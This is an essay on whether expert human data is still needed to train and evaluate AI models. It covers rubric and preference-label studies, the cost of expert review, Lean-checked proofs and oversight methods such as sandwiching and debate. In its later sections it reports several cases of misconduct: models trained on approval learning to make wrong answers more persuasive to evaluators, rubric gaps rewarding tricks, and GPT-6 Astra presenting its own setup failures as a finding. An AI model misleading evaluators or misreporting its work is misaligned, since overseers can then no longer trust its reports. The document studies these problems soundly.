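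*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, trained Qwen models on medical rubrics that AI had written from a list of physicians' criteria. Qwen3-8B gained 15.4 points on HealthBench, which is graded with rubrics, but less than 0.1 points on each of two medical multiple-choice exams, though a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 7.2 points on one of the exams as well as 16.5 on HealthBench. Rubrics may teach a model to ask about symptoms and explain risks, which multiple-choice exams do not test. They may also teach it to mention whatever checklists usually contain. HealthBench scores can't distinguish these explanations, but having physicians compare whole answers could.

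Gunjal and colleagues scored the models with physicians' rubrics, which should have favoured the model trained on physicians' rubrics. This makes it more striking that the model trained on AI rubrics written with reference answers did at least as well. In a fairer test, the physicians' advantage over AI rubrics written without reference answers might also be smaller than 2.8 points.

An LLM judge can introduce the same kind of bias. If one judge grades answers in both training and testing, the model may learn to produce answers that judge scores highly. Tkachenko and colleagues checked for this by having two other models regrade the final answers, and the difference they had found remained.

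### Specialists' preference labels

HelpSteer3-Preference is the best public data on specialists for preference comparisons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a separate reward model on each annotator group's labels. The table gives each model's accuracy on two benchmarks for distinguishing better answers from worse ones. Agreement is the weighted kappa after the team removed outlying ratings.

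| Questions | Requirement for annotators | Comparisons | Agreement | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | No specialist qualification | 18,638 | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | Software engineering experience | 8,857 | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Languages other than English | Fluency in the language | 8,063 | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
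| General, science and code together | Mixed | 32,413 | – | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The science graduates' labels produced about as good a reward model as the generalists' labels, with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Each graduate label may have improved the model more. But the groups judged different questions, and science questions may be more useful for training than requests for stories or advice. The generalists' last 10,000 comparisons may also have added little.

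A reward model trained only on the engineers' labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, compared with 59.5% for the generalists' labels and 66.7% for the science graduates'. The engineers' expertise did not help on this test because NVIDIA had asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark counts only whether the code is right.

The label guidelines or the vendor may also explain why the multilingual data did best on RM-Bench. A different company, Translated, managed the annotators for that data. The reward model trained on their labels had a much weaker preference for long answers than the one trained on the three English sets. It picked a short good answer over a short bad one 84.7% of the time, and over a long bad one 78.3% of the time. The English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%.

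However, a higher reward-model score did not guarantee a better chatbot. The NVIDIA team used the reward models to train Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which initially scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard. The multilingual reward model raised this to 69.8, and the English one, which had the lower RM-Bench score, raised it to 87.0. An older reward model, from the HelpSteer2 project, raised it to 80.7. The English data improved on the older data by 6.3 points, but it had more than three times as many comparisons in addition to the specialists' labels. NVIDIA did not report results for a chatbot trained on the generalist part alone, which would have separated the effect of the specialists' labels from that of the extra comparisons.

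### Automatic checks as a substitute

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human graders with a verifiable reward. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model. According to Rezaei and colleagues, DeepSeek skipped the imitation stage and trained the model entirely by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. This removes the need for people to write demonstrations or compare answers, but someone still has to supply the questions and either the correct answers or a program that tests the model's output.

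The Ant Group team measured how much rubrics add when an answer key exists. Doctoral students wrote 103 criteria for mathematical reasoning, and AI turned the ones relevant to each problem into a rubric. The table compares copies of Qwen3-8B trained on the same problems with three kinds of reward.

| Reward during training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 37.8% | 89.2% | 58.7% |
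| Rubrics without the students' list | 33.0% | 89.7% | 57.6% |
| Rubrics based on the students' list | 41.6% | 90.9% | 59.0% |

The expert-based rubrics were best on all three tests, but not by much. AIME, an American school competition, had 30 problems across its 2024 papers, so a lead of 3.9 points is about one extra problem. Rubrics made without the list did worse on two of the tests than checking only the final answer. When a reliable answer key exists, rubrics improve results slightly at best and can make them worse.

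Developers can extend automatic checking to medicine with multiple-choice questions. Gunjal and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method improved a 3-billion-parameter model on clinical questions. But a model guessing among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, and an exam question about bicarbonate would not check whether the model warns against overcorrection. In Ant Group's experiment, Qwen3-8B improved greatly on open-ended medical questions while its exam scores barely changed. The two kinds of test appear to measure different skills, so training on exam questions may do little to improve the answers that patients and physicians need.

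### AI annotators and better AI rubrics

Where no automatic check exists, a developer can ask a language model to do the expert's labelling. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 examples from finance, law and biomedicine on which experts had agreed. Four models, including GPT-4o, received the experts' written guidelines and matched between 64% and 69% of the labels on average. Results varied widely within law, from 84–87% on one dataset to 43–47% on another.

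Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy. Two models designed for long reasoning did only slightly better. Accuracy rose when three models read one another's reasons and labelled again, but one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its first answer even when it was wrong.

These models are all several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a developer could get today. Tseng and colleagues also had no generalists label the examples and did not measure how often one expert working alone would match the agreed label. A single expert would probably also fall short of a perfect score.

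Tkachenko and colleagues used stronger models and a more elaborate method to write rubrics. In their Rubricon system, GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The system then checks the rubric for gaps. One step generates a deliberately bad answer, has a reviewer model find its faults, and adds criteria for any the rubric missed. Another step tries to satisfy every criterion and checks what a good answer would still need. Finally, the system removes criteria that the weak model meets more often than the strong one.

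The researchers had eight models answer each task, then ranked the answers once with Rubricon's rubric and once with an expert's. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This means the two rubrics put roughly 65% of pairs of answers in the same order, when chance would give 50%. Two experts writing separate rubrics for the same task would not produce identical rankings either, and without their correlation for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from faults in the AI rubrics.

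Rubricon did better in training than its modest correlation might suggest. Tkachenko and colleagues used its rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, then tested the model on 500 others, using physicians' rubrics to score its answers. In relative terms, the model's score rose by 20.5% and ended 4.5% above that of a copy trained on rubrics from the next-best automatic method. The reported figures imply a rise from about 61% to 73%, compared with 70% for the copy.

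The researchers did not train a copy of the model on the physicians' existing rubrics for the same 1,204 questions. Doing so would have shown how much of the benefit of those rubrics Rubricon had captured. Handshake sells expert work, and the researchers recommend that experts always review and improve the automatic rubrics. They say this takes much less time than writing rubrics from scratch, but report no experiment on how much the review improves a trained model.

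Rubricon also used some expert material: human-written example answers for HealthBench and experts' step-by-step reasoning for a benchmark in finance and law. Its rankings agreed most closely with the experts' rankings on the finance and law tasks, where the correlation was 0.52.

### How far a little human guidance goes

Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, tested the value of human guidance for preference labels at a much larger scale. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from public datasets of paired answers, many with unreliable labels. People checked a small part of the data under strict rules. Language models labelled the rest, and for each new pair they were shown similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

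The software also sent the models more work where the reward model was weak. If the reward model chose the wrong answer in a human-checked pair, the software fetched eight similar pairs for labelling. If it was right with 90% confidence, the software fetched one. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs, which it then expanded to 26 million without further human checks. The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters.

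Liu and colleagues measured how much each step in the first round contributed. Filtering the data with AI alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over unaided AI labels. A little human guidance therefore recovered less than half of the benefit of human work.

Another of their experiments bears on whether annotators need to be experts. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs. Their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, and by 3.2 points when they also had search engines, AI assistants and the full set of rules. The gain of 0.4 may be noise, because the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, but the gain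 of 3.2 is much larger than that difference. A developer could get more from giving its present annotators better tools and instructions than from replacing them, at least for general preference labels. Liu and colleagues did not compare credentialed annotators with others, so specialists with the same tools might have improved the model still more.

Ant Group's medical experiment tested more directly how much of a model's training a few experts can guide. Physicians wrote 50 general criteria, such as checks on safety and completeness. AI then selected the relevant ones for each question, made them specific, and edited the results. The main training set had 14,713 questions, or almost 300 for every criterion the physicians wrote. Experts also inspected samples and corrected faults, so they contributed more than the 50 criteria.

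In a smaller test with 4,865 questions, Qwen3-8B began with a score of 45.4% on part of HealthBench. Training on rubrics that came with the questions raised it to 47.3%, and training on rubrics based on the physicians' list and then edited by AI raised it to 50.5%. Wang and colleagues at Ant Group credit the physicians' list for the 3.3-point difference, but their results suggest that most of it came from the editing. Training on the list-based rubrics before they were edited gave a score of 48.2%, only 0.9 points higher than training on the rubrics that came with the questions. Nobody applied the same editing to those other rubrics, so the list could have contributed anywhere from very little to most of the 3.3 points.

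Experts can contribute even less by supplying only an exam. *OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write instructions for producing medical questions and answers from published texts. The model earned a reward when training on the resulting question would move the target model's parameters in a direction that improved its exam answers. No expert had to describe a good training question, but calculating the reward requires exam questions with correct answers.

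The medical results were mixed. The trained model scored 58.8% on the MedQA exam, up from 51.5%, and matched the model trained on the best competing dataset. But Fan and colleagues had used MedQA's test questions to guide the method, which inflates that score. On part of HealthBench, their model scored 74.8%, below the 80.4% scored by a model trained on another AI-made dataset.

### Where expert input is hard to replace

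The table sets the training experiments on rubrics and preferences beside the test described at the start of the section.

| Experiment | Training data compared on the same questions | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Experts only | Rubrics from Surge and from two other benchmarks |
| Rezaei and colleagues | People, AI, and people with AI additions | Scale's human rubrics and four public benchmarks |
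| Gunjal and colleagues | Physicians, AI, and AI with reference answers | Physicians' rubrics |
| Wang and colleagues (Ant Group) | Rubrics with and without an expert list | Physicians' rubrics and mathematics tests |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Two AI methods | Physicians' rubrics |
| Wang and colleagues (NVIDIA) | None, since each group judged different questions | Public benchmarks |
| Liu and colleagues | People, AI, and AI with human examples | Public benchmarks for reward models |

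None of these seven experiments had generalists and specialists work on the same questions, so they can't show whether developers gained anything by replacing generalists with specialists, as xAI did in 2025. They do show the effect of replacing human work with AI. Human rubrics beat unaided AI rubrics by two to three points on tests that favoured the human ones, and reference answers or later AI criteria made at least as much difference. This margin is far smaller than Mercor's view requires and fits better with Greenblatt's view that developers need a limited core of expert data.

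The core is hardest to do without when a question has no automatic check and the model has not already learned the standard. A model trained on many texts about acidosis can probably write a fair rubric for the bicarbonate question. It is much less likely to write a fair one for how a particular bank wants its analysts to present a risky loan, because the bank never published its rules. All the experiments used questions about public knowledge or everyday tasks, so they did not test the unwritten professional knowledge for which developers now hire former bankers and lawyers.

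Experts are also hard to replace in testing. Four of the nine teams used HealthBench to check whether their models had improved, and a developer that stopped buying expert rubrics for training would still need a test like it. Testing takes much less expert time than training data does, since many teams can use the same test for years.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. In most of these experiments, a small model was trained on rubrics written by a much stronger one. For example, GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for a model with 9 billion parameters. Foody's claim that a model can't write good standards for its own work is about leading models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

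One result from Gunjal and colleagues comes close to testing whether expert input trains better models than cheaper substitutes. A Qwen model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench. It scored 31.9% when Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size, wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and 23.9% when an AI judge used no rubric. Qwen-7B-Instruct's rubrics therefore provided about three-quarters of the gain from physicians' rubrics, although a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, did the grading. Small models make many mistakes that they can recognise when prompted to list what a good answer needs. A leading model makes fewer such mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones that it would also write into its rubrics.

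## How much of the hardest work experts can check

If a leading model would write its own mistakes into a rubric, someone who knows better has to find them. A physician can do that in a few minutes on the bicarbonate question. But models now produce reports that would take a professional a full day and proofs that run to a thousand pages. Too few qualified people may have time to read such work, and those who do may not be able to tell whether it is right. Hiring more experts adds reading time but doesn't help if none of them can recognise the error.

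### The supply of expert hours

Mercor was paying its contractors about $4 million a day in August 2026. At $100 an hour, that is 40,000 hours of work a day, or about 1.3 hours for each of the 30,000 people who work on its platform each week. Foody's figure of 2.5 million hours for the second quarter comes to about 27,000 hours a day. The two figures are consistent given how fast Mercor is growing, but both come from the company.

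The whole industry may have four or five times as many hours. If customers spend $10 billion on human data in 2026, annotators receive two-thirds of it, and all of them are specialists earning $100 an hour, they work about 180,000 hours a day. The actual number of specialist hours is probably lower, because some of the money goes to generalists.

How much work experts can check in these hours depends on how long each piece takes to check. OpenAI measured this for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work with tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, industrial engineering and journalism. For the 220 tasks OpenAI published, a specialist needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt.

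At 109 minutes per review, Mercor's 40,000 hours a day would cover about 22,000 reviews. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, finished a task in about four and a half minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as the specialists. If one copy of GPT-5 ran nonstop, 24 specialists would have to be reviewing at all times to keep up. All of Mercor's contractors could keep up with fewer than 70 copies.

Training needs even more checking. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 tasks of this length, with 64 attempts at each. Reviewing all 6.4 million attempts would take 11.6 million hours, or about 290 days of Mercor's entire supply, and cost about $1.2 billion in pay.

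Reviewing everything also limits what a company can gain by using AI. In Patwardhan and colleagues' comparisons, specialists preferred GPT-5's work to a human professional's 39% of the time. If a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the average time per task is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

This saves only 11% of the original 404 minutes. Even if the model always succeeded, the professional would work only 3.6 times as fast, because nearly all the remaining time is review. Patwardhan and colleagues note that review should get quicker with practice, but that their calculation leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. As models improve, a company gains more by skipping the review, but unnoticed mistakes would then reach the customer.

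A developer can save time by checking a random sample. If specialists review 1,000 tasks and reject 5%, the true rejection rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. Reviewing the sample takes about 1,800 hours, less than 5% of Mercor's daily supply. But the developer still won't know which of the unread tasks failed. If a disastrous error occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one.

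Expert hours also aren't interchangeable. A tax lawyer can't check a treatment plan, and few physicists could check a long proof in another branch of physics. The supply of hours can therefore run out in a narrow field while Mercor has thousands to spare in others.

### What a rubric saves and what it misses

An LLM judge can reuse a rubric. If it grades 320 attempts with the bicarbonate rubric, the four hours that two physicians spend on that rubric come to 45 seconds per attempt. Longer tasks need longer rubrics. If each took ten hours to write, Mercor's contractors could write 4,000 a day. An LLM judge that used each rubric 320 times could then grade 1.28 million attempts, compared with 22,000 if the same people reviewed the attempts themselves.

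In exchange, the developer loses whatever the expert would have noticed in the answer. Suppose a model meets all seven criteria of the bicarbonate rubric, then adds that a nurse can save time by giving calcium through the same line. This advice is dangerous because the two drugs form solid particles when mixed. The answer still earns 5.3 out of 5.3 because the rubric has no criterion about calcium. A physician reading it would probably object at once and could add a criterion for next time, but someone has to read such an answer first.

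Training makes these gaps more serious because the model makes so many attempts. If an unforeseen trick appears in only 1% of attempts, the chance that it appears at least once in 64 attempts at a task is 47%. If the trick also scores higher than the honest attempts, training makes it more common, so a gap that would hardly matter when grading a few answers can affect most of the model's answers.

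A rubric can also penalize an answer that is better than the expert's. The bicarbonate question doesn't give the cause of the acidosis. If the cause is diabetes, physicians usually treat it with fluids and insulin, and reserve bicarbonate for patients whose blood is even more acidic. An answer that explained this and recommended waiting for the diagnosis would fail the criterion for 150 mEq. This problem grows as models improve, because their answers will more often include something the rubric's writer didn't consider.

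Some faults are hard to express as a criterion. An answer can mention everything on the list and still leave a doctor unsure what to do, because it gives equal space to the dose and to ten minor warnings. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Anthropic's Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he found it often as good as a human expert but well behind people in some areas. He wrote that its weaknesses had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. Experts would have to be able to describe such weaknesses before they could write criteria for them.

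### How well specialists judge professional work

GDPval is also the broadest evidence on whether specialists can judge such work when they have enough time. OpenAI required its specialists to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of them to write tasks. Other specialists in the same occupation then read each request and its reference files, and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

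The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The specialists agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model won, 0 if the human won and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If the graders never declared ties and chose each side half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71% would correspond to a kappa of 0.42.

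If one piece of work was always better and the specialists' errors were independent, this much disagreement would mean that each specialist was right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92%. But part of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste, because the specialists also considered style, layout and relevance.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other specialists to re-rate cases in which GPT-5 had lost. The specialists rated GPT-5's work as better in about 23% of cases and as acceptable but weaker than the human's in 48%. They rated it as bad or catastrophic in the other 29% or so, including roughly 3% rated catastrophic, for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Specialists were therefore often deciding between two usable pieces of work, where a wrong choice does little damage.

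Agreement was highest for the weakest models because their work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models approach the specialists' level, agreement should fall towards 50%, which is hard to interpret. Two perfect judges would disagree half the time if they had to choose between equally good reports, but so would two judges who couldn't see a serious error in one of them. A developer could tell these cases apart only if it had another way to know which report was right.

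Comparison with human work is also unreliable when the professional who did the task and the one who graded it share a mistaken belief. The grader won't mark a model down for repeating the mistake, and may prefer the professional's work to that of a model that avoids it.

OpenAI trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the specialists 66% of the time, only five points less than the specialists agreed with one another. But if chance agreement is 50%, the grader's margin above chance was about three-quarters of the specialists'. It was also less reliable on the strongest OpenAI models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own answers. It could not properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks, and OpenAI still recommended human experts.

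Newer GDPval scores mostly compare models with each other. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on its version of the test, with an Elo rating of 1890, and GPT-5.5 second, with 1769. The 121-point lead gives Opus 4.8 an expected score of about 67% in a direct comparison. The ratings don't show how often a specialist would prefer either model's work to a colleague's. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, gives no GDPval score. On AutomationBench, another test of professional tasks, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

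Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval chose the wrong fields by targeting the largest parts of the economy. The benchmark they released in November covers work for which they expect customers to pay for the strongest models, such as chip design, biology, quantitative trading and AI research. They needed 14 specialised data companies to write its 206 tasks. Experts who can check work in these fields are probably scarcer and more expensive than experts in the fields GDPval covers.

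### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each received 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

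Epoch graded the results with rubrics based on what it expects of its employees. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that every task would have been rejected or revised if a human had submitted it. A rubric used as a training signal might therefore give a reward of 0.65 to work that an employer would not accept until someone had fixed it.

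The criteria also differ in difficulty. Models could earn points by suggesting promising research directions, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could write, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

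This error would be easy to miss in a finished report because the failure rate was real, the calculation could be correct, and the conclusion would sound interesting. To catch it, a reader would have to look at how Astra set up the experiment and know that a model that runs out of room looks the same in the results as one that can't solve the problem. A rubric might ask whether the report states a finding and supports it with data, and the faulty report could meet both criteria.

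Epoch's staff did catch it. They also rejected a chart by Fable 5.1 that contained far too much information to be readable, although Fable had seen many examples of Epoch's style. People who do this kind of work can still recognise many of the strongest models' mistakes. Epoch had no answer key to compare its verdicts with, so the number of mistakes its staff missed is unknown.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a test of these newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks. Again, none met the standard for employees. But Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Eleven tasks at one organisation are too few to say how quickly others will follow.

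### When training on approval makes errors harder to see

Experts can get worse at spotting errors even if they know as much as before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early experiment on this, with models much weaker than today's. Researchers trained the models to answer questions and write programs, using an imperfect reward that stood in for human judgment. Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing to people who had limited time to evaluate them.

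To find out whether the imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models with a perfect one, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to give the right answer but not to explain it well, so many evaluators chose "unsure".

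Approval was therefore an unreliable sign of accuracy. People accepted wrong answers from a model trained on a flawed reward, and they also hesitated over correct answers from a model trained on ground truth.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose a physician accepts 90% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and 30% of its answers are wrong. She accepts 69% of all answers, and about 9% of those are wrong. After the developer trains the model on her approval, only 20% of its answers are wrong, but they are so persuasive that she accepts half of them, while still accepting 90% of the correct ones. Her approval rate rises to 82%, but about 12% of the answers she accepts are now wrong, so anyone relying on her approval is worse off.

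The 2024 result is hard to apply to experts because its evaluators had a time limit. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison and could check details that a hurried reader would have to take on trust. But reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Specialists offer poor protection against persuasive errors if they have to work that fast.

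### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a developer can check most of the work without relying on a reader's judgment. Proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program checks each step, and its accuracy doesn't depend on how persuasive the explanation is or how long the proof runs.

In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems written by leading mathematicians, and acknowledged that it was hard to establish whether the proofs were correct without expert review. After feedback from experts, the company thought at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. When one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in discrete geometry, OpenAI had a group of outside mathematicians check the proof, and they also wrote a companion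 paper explaining it.

By August, a model could do the formal checking itself. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions that an internal version of Astra found using about $2,000 of tokens in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. At $100 an hour, $2,000 would buy 20 hours of a specialist's time, which might not be enough to check one difficult proof by hand.

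Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. OpenAI also announced that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Suppose someone writes this in Lean as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes p and q for which p − q is at most 186", but forgets to require that p is the larger. Then p = 3 and q = 1,009 count as a pair, because 3 − 1,009 is −1,006. So do 3 and any larger prime, which makes the statement trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would show nothing about how close primes can be.

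A mathematician would notice this mistake quickly, but similar mistakes are harder to spot in problems whose definitions take up many pages. Solving the Yang–Mills problem requires constructing a mathematically sound version of the theories that physicists use to describe particles, and proving that the lightest particle in them has a mass above zero. Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to translate physicists' requirements for such a theory into exact definitions. If one of the definitions is too weak, the proof may be about something simpler than what physicists meant.

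OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version, while the written proof remained unreleased. Lean had already checked the reasoning, so people only had to judge the theorem's statement and definitions. This takes specialist knowledge but far less time than reading the full proof. Since OpenAI chose the physicists, others in the field will want to examine the definitions themselves.

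Machine checking also works only for people who have the formal proof. OpenAI told reporters on a call that an internal model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not yet published the proof, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said he had not seen it. Buckmaster and Levent Alpoge, who were working on related problems, published their own papers with Lean proofs that anyone could check.

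Because the Navier–Stokes proof is written in Lean, outsiders can check the result without following how the agents found it. The project used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. Even if people could follow that work as fast as the agents produced it, doing so would take all of Mercor's expert time for 22 days.

A developer training a model on mathematics needs to know only whether each proof is correct. Once people have agreed on the formal statement, Lean can check any number of attempts without taking more of their time. Lean rejects any attempt with a mistake in the reasoning, which could get full marks under a rubric. Mathematicians still have to explain why a proof works and decide what to study next.

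### Work that no program can fully check

Most professions have nothing comparable to Lean. Software comes closest, because a computer can run the code and, for some programs, prove that it meets a formal specification. In other professions, automatic checks cover only part of the work.

| Field | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what matters and colleagues could maintain the code |
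| Accounting | Whether the figures add up and match the records | Whether an estimate, such as the value of a risky loan, is reasonable |
| Law | Whether the cited cases exist and the quotations are exact | Whether the argument fits the client's situation and might persuade a judge |
| Medicine | Whether a dose lies within a set range | Whether the treatment suits this patient |
| Empirical research | Whether the analysis runs and gives the same numbers again | Whether the experiment answers the question |

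The judgments in the last column can't be formally proved correct, because nobody has written down exact rules for a reasonable estimate or a persuasive argument. Outcomes such as a court ruling or a patient's recovery eventually provide some evidence, but a ruling can take years, and a patient may recover despite a bad dose. A developer would need many similar cases to learn from such outcomes, and could not ethically let a model try risky treatments to collect them.

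GDPval probably makes this work look easier to judge than it is. Its tasks give the full context in the request, and graders described the instructions as well specified in 89% of their ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Someone checking such a task would need to know the company or the client as well as the profession.

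Open-ended research is harder still to check, because even the people doing it may not know for some time whether they have succeeded. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one way to find qualified judges. The researchers took two unpublished AI papers and asked the people who wrote them to state the main question each paper answered. They gave AI agents the questions, computing power and thousands of dollars' worth of access to models, but not the papers. The papers' authors graded the results as they would a conference submission. They could recognise where an agent went wrong because they had already worked on the same question. A developer can't hire anyone with that advantage for a problem that no human has solved.

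## Whether AI assistance extends what experts can check

When experts can't judge a model's work unaided, a developer can give them an AI assistant that explains the work, looks up sources or points out possible errors. But the assistant can be wrong too, and the experts may not notice. To test whether this help improves people's judgments, researchers need tasks with known answers.

### Sandwiching and the expert as yardstick

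*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts judge answers with AI help, and the researchers measure how closely their judgments match those of the experts.

On the bicarbonate question, generalists might ask an assistant about acidosis and then decide which of two treatment plans is safer. Physicians would judge the same plans separately. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts' judgments must stay out of training entirely. Otherwise the method might work only because experts had helped, and would fail once no better expert was available.

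Besides labeling training data, experts can provide the reference answers that sandwiching uses to evaluate methods of supervising a model. If three physicians each spend ten minutes per question on 500 questions, at $100 an hour, the answers cost $25,000, and researchers can reuse them to test many methods.

Another commenter pointed out that experts can also stand in for the less knowledgeable group if researchers give them too little time or withhold some facts. That setup is closer to the problem facing a developer that has hired physicians but can't pay them to spend an hour on every answer.

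A yardstick based on experts' answers is only as accurate as those answers. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the expert is right with probability e and the assisted judge with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability pe + (1 − p)(1 − e). The table compares a judge who is right 80% of the time with one who is right 95% of the time.

| Expert's accuracy | Agreement with the 80% judge | Agreement with the 95% judge | Difference |
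|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| 90% | 74% | 86% | 12 points |
| 70% | 62% | 68% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |

Scoring judges against experts' answers can't distinguish a better judge from a worse one when no expert knows the answer. The scores can also mislead when experts do give an answer, because a judge who shares their mistakes scores higher than one who makes none.

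*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested AI Consult, a tool that helps clinicians avoid errors, and found that its measured benefit depended on who rated the clinicians' decisions. Agreement between the physicians who rated them was low (kappa 0.26), slightly lower than their agreement with the models GPT-4.1 (0.28) and o3 (0.31). The tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7% according to the physicians' ratings, and by 21.5% and 19.1% according to the two models' ratings. Random mistakes by the physicians would make the benefit look smaller, but the models may also favor decisions that another model has influenced.

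Cotra started by assuming that methods that let non-experts match experts have a good chance of still working when the model surpasses everyone, but nobody can test this directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research from 2025 that measured oversight in four kinds of game and found that in all four, it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A method that works while physicians are still ahead of the model may therefore work less well once the model overtakes them, when nobody can measure the decline.

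### Early experiments, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran question-answering experiments based on sandwiching to test whether a model could help non-experts approximate expert judgment. Later researchers focused on help from AI critics, which look for faults, and from debates between models.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) critiqued code to help people find bugs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that it outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT also faced a trade-off between finding more real faults and reporting fewer false ones.

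In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the mistakes with a single human adviser to the adviser hiding the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped in this setting, with language models as the debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that stronger advisers made the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments less accurate, because judges agreed with them more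 often.

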